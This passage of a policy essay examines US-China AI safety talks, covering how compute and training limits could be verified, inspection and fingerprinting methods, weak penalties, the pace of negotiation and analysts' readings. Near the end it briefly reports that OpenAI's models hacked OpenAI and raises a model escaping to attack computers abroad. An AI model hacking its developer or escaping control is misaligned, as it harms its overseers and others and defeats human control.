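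Outsiders can also test models after release. Many Chinese developers let anyone download theirs, and *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing to help make biological weapons. But a developer can use a model internally for months before outsiders know what it can do. Anthropic told the public about its Mythos model's hacking abilities in April 2026, when it decided not to release the model, but a less forthcoming company could have kept them secret.

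Training methods are the hardest to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports an estimate that developers created about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice, but a government could make a lot of progress before then.

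### Checking without stealing secrets

A visible building may still be doing forbidden work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into checking that a developer's account of its work is true, and checking that no large amount of computing is missing from that account. They describe six sources of evidence:

- records kept by the chips themselves
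- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Governments could set up the last three fairly soon, although a loyal workforce can keep a secret, as thousands of Soviet scientists did. The technical methods need much more research before anyone could rely on them against a determined cheat.

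The technical methods might avoid the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating also sees too many secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a device on a data centre's outside connection to record a time and a digital fingerprint for everything that passes through. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data itself. If challenged later, the developer would have to show that the work it had declared matched the recorded fingerprints. The method could expose undeclared work, but someone would still have to decide whether the declared work was safe.

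*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. But physical inspection is also what rivals have refused most often. Drug companies and the Pentagon helped to defeat inspections under the BWC, and a trained AI model is easier to steal than a vaccine factory, because a thief can copy it onto a few disks.

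Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research itself, including search warrants and stationing auditors inside companies. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI, so interviewing many of them is conceivable. Interviews will become less useful as AI does more of the research, because software can copy itself and work without human colleagues who might report it. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, but acknowledges that many of these methods are not ready.

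### Penalties, promises and private owners

In 2015 Xi could avoid specific sanctions by making a specific promise. No comparable bargain exists for AI. Washington restricts chip sales mainly to preserve its lead, so China could not end the restrictions by making its models safer and would not obviously face more of them if it were careless. The United States faces even less pressure, because no government has said what it would do if American developers ignored the summit declarations.

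The promises are also loose. "Human control" has no natural dividing line like that of a nuclear test ban, where a device either explodes or doesn't (though governments argue about very small explosions). Baker and colleagues suggest more exact rules, such as requiring developers to test whether a model would help someone build weapons of mass destruction before they release it widely. They acknowledge that nobody has settled which rules of this kind would reduce the danger.

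The Soviet leadership had trouble controlling its own ministry, but in China and the United States most AI capability belongs to private companies with shareholders and customers, so control is a different problem. Governments can still intervene quickly. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted foreigners' access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). The government later lifted the restriction on Fable. The order limited who could use finished models, which is easier than controlling what a company trains.

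Some AI executives are more willing to accept restraint than their government is. The German Marshall Fund reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agree with Dario Amodei's call to pace development, which Trump rejected. In the biological and cyber cases, by contrast, governments usually had to restrain reluctant agencies. An AI company that slowed down voluntarily would lose customers to one that didn't, so these executives may need a government rule before they can slow down.

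### Slow talks and fast models

The nuclear test ban took more than two and a half years to negotiate, which was quick compared with the BWC protocol. Nuclear weapons changed little in that time, but AI changes much faster. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 9% behind American ones on benchmark scores in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue. By early October, soon after the first session, the gap was about 3%, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Benchmark scores are a rough measure, but a government that believed it was catching up or losing its lead would have reason to revise its position between meetings.

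Progress also weakens any limit that the talks produce. Many proposals for an AI treaty would regulate computing power above some threshold. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same danger. Each reduction would extend the treaty to smaller data centers, which satellites cannot tell from hotels. A verification scheme that worked when governments signed the treaty could fail a few years later even if no one cheated.

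### How analysts read the talks

Many American specialists who favour talks with China want to keep them narrow. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would start with how each country tests models for the most extreme risks, without revealing methods that could help someone misuse them. MacCarthy and Schonander think each government should describe its practices and adopt whatever it finds useful in the other's, rather than negotiate. They offer the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons as a model, because each side already had its own reasons for keeping humans in control and the two had to negotiate only the timing and context of the announcement.

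James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings Institution event in October that arms control was the wrong framework for now. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition.

Talks in which neither side gives anything up cannot produce restraint, except perhaps much later. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI and modest ones on America's. Supporters of narrow talks answer that trust must come first, and MacCarthy and Schonander point out that American and Soviet experts worked together on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques during the Cold War. That is a fair precedent for technical cooperation between enemies,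 but those experts were developing ways to check limits on weapons, and the AI talks have no such limits to check.

Others value the talks for what the United States can learn from them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, as saying that the talks provide "visibility into where China is going." She also asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This is a reasonable argument for Americans, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible.

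A more suspicious reading is that China joins safety talks to get relief from chip controls. Its focus on the controls at the 2024 Geneva meeting is some evidence for this. Singer supports talks but rejects any exchange of chips for safety commitments. The best evidence against the suspicious reading is that in 2026 China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel while the United States kept chip controls out of the discussion, and the Communist Party limited purchases of the chips that Washington did offer. China may still hope for relief later, but the two sides can cooperate now even if it does. Even McGuire, who wants tighter controls, thinks such controls would not rule out cooperation on safety.

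Chinese scholars often see American safety policy as disguised containment, and they can point to real exclusions. Anthropic gave about 150 organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos to strengthen their defences but included no Chinese institution, and Amodei refused a request from a Chinese think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure to restrict open models as a covert attempt to hold back China's AI industry.

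The containment argument is strong on chips and weaker on testing. Washington's pre-release reviews and its September accord impose work on American companies, so they seem unlikely to be meant to hold back Chinese ones. Chinese researchers have also found dangers independently. Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. But American officials weaken their case when they present safety and keeping ahead of China as a single policy.

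### Where the comparison breaks down

Because the BWC bans a class of weapons, a defector like Pasechnik could show that the Soviet Union was breaking a treaty. The AI forums ban almost nothing, so a defector from an AI laboratory could reveal something alarming but in most cases could not show that a government had broken an international promise. A clean record is therefore even weaker evidence of restraint for AI than it was for the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues criticised.

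Countries could also give up biological weapons without giving up medical research, because the treaty still allowed work on vaccines and other peaceful research. With AI, the same model may be useful to both hackers and hospitals, so a limit on capability would restrict both uses. Rules on testing or use would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits, but they would also leave more of the race for capability unrestricted.

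The most hopeful difference is that loss of control would harm the developer too. OpenAI's models hacked OpenAI in July 2026. A government has a selfish reason to prevent such accidents at home, and some reason to help its rival prevent them, because a model that escapes in one country can attack computers in another. This cooperation requires less trust than disarmament because a country can make its own models safer without becoming easier to attack.

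Self-interest has not always been enough, though. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet government lied about the cause and moved production elsewhere. Officials who believe a rival is about to overtake them may accept a risk to their own population, particularly if they think they can keep an accident secret.
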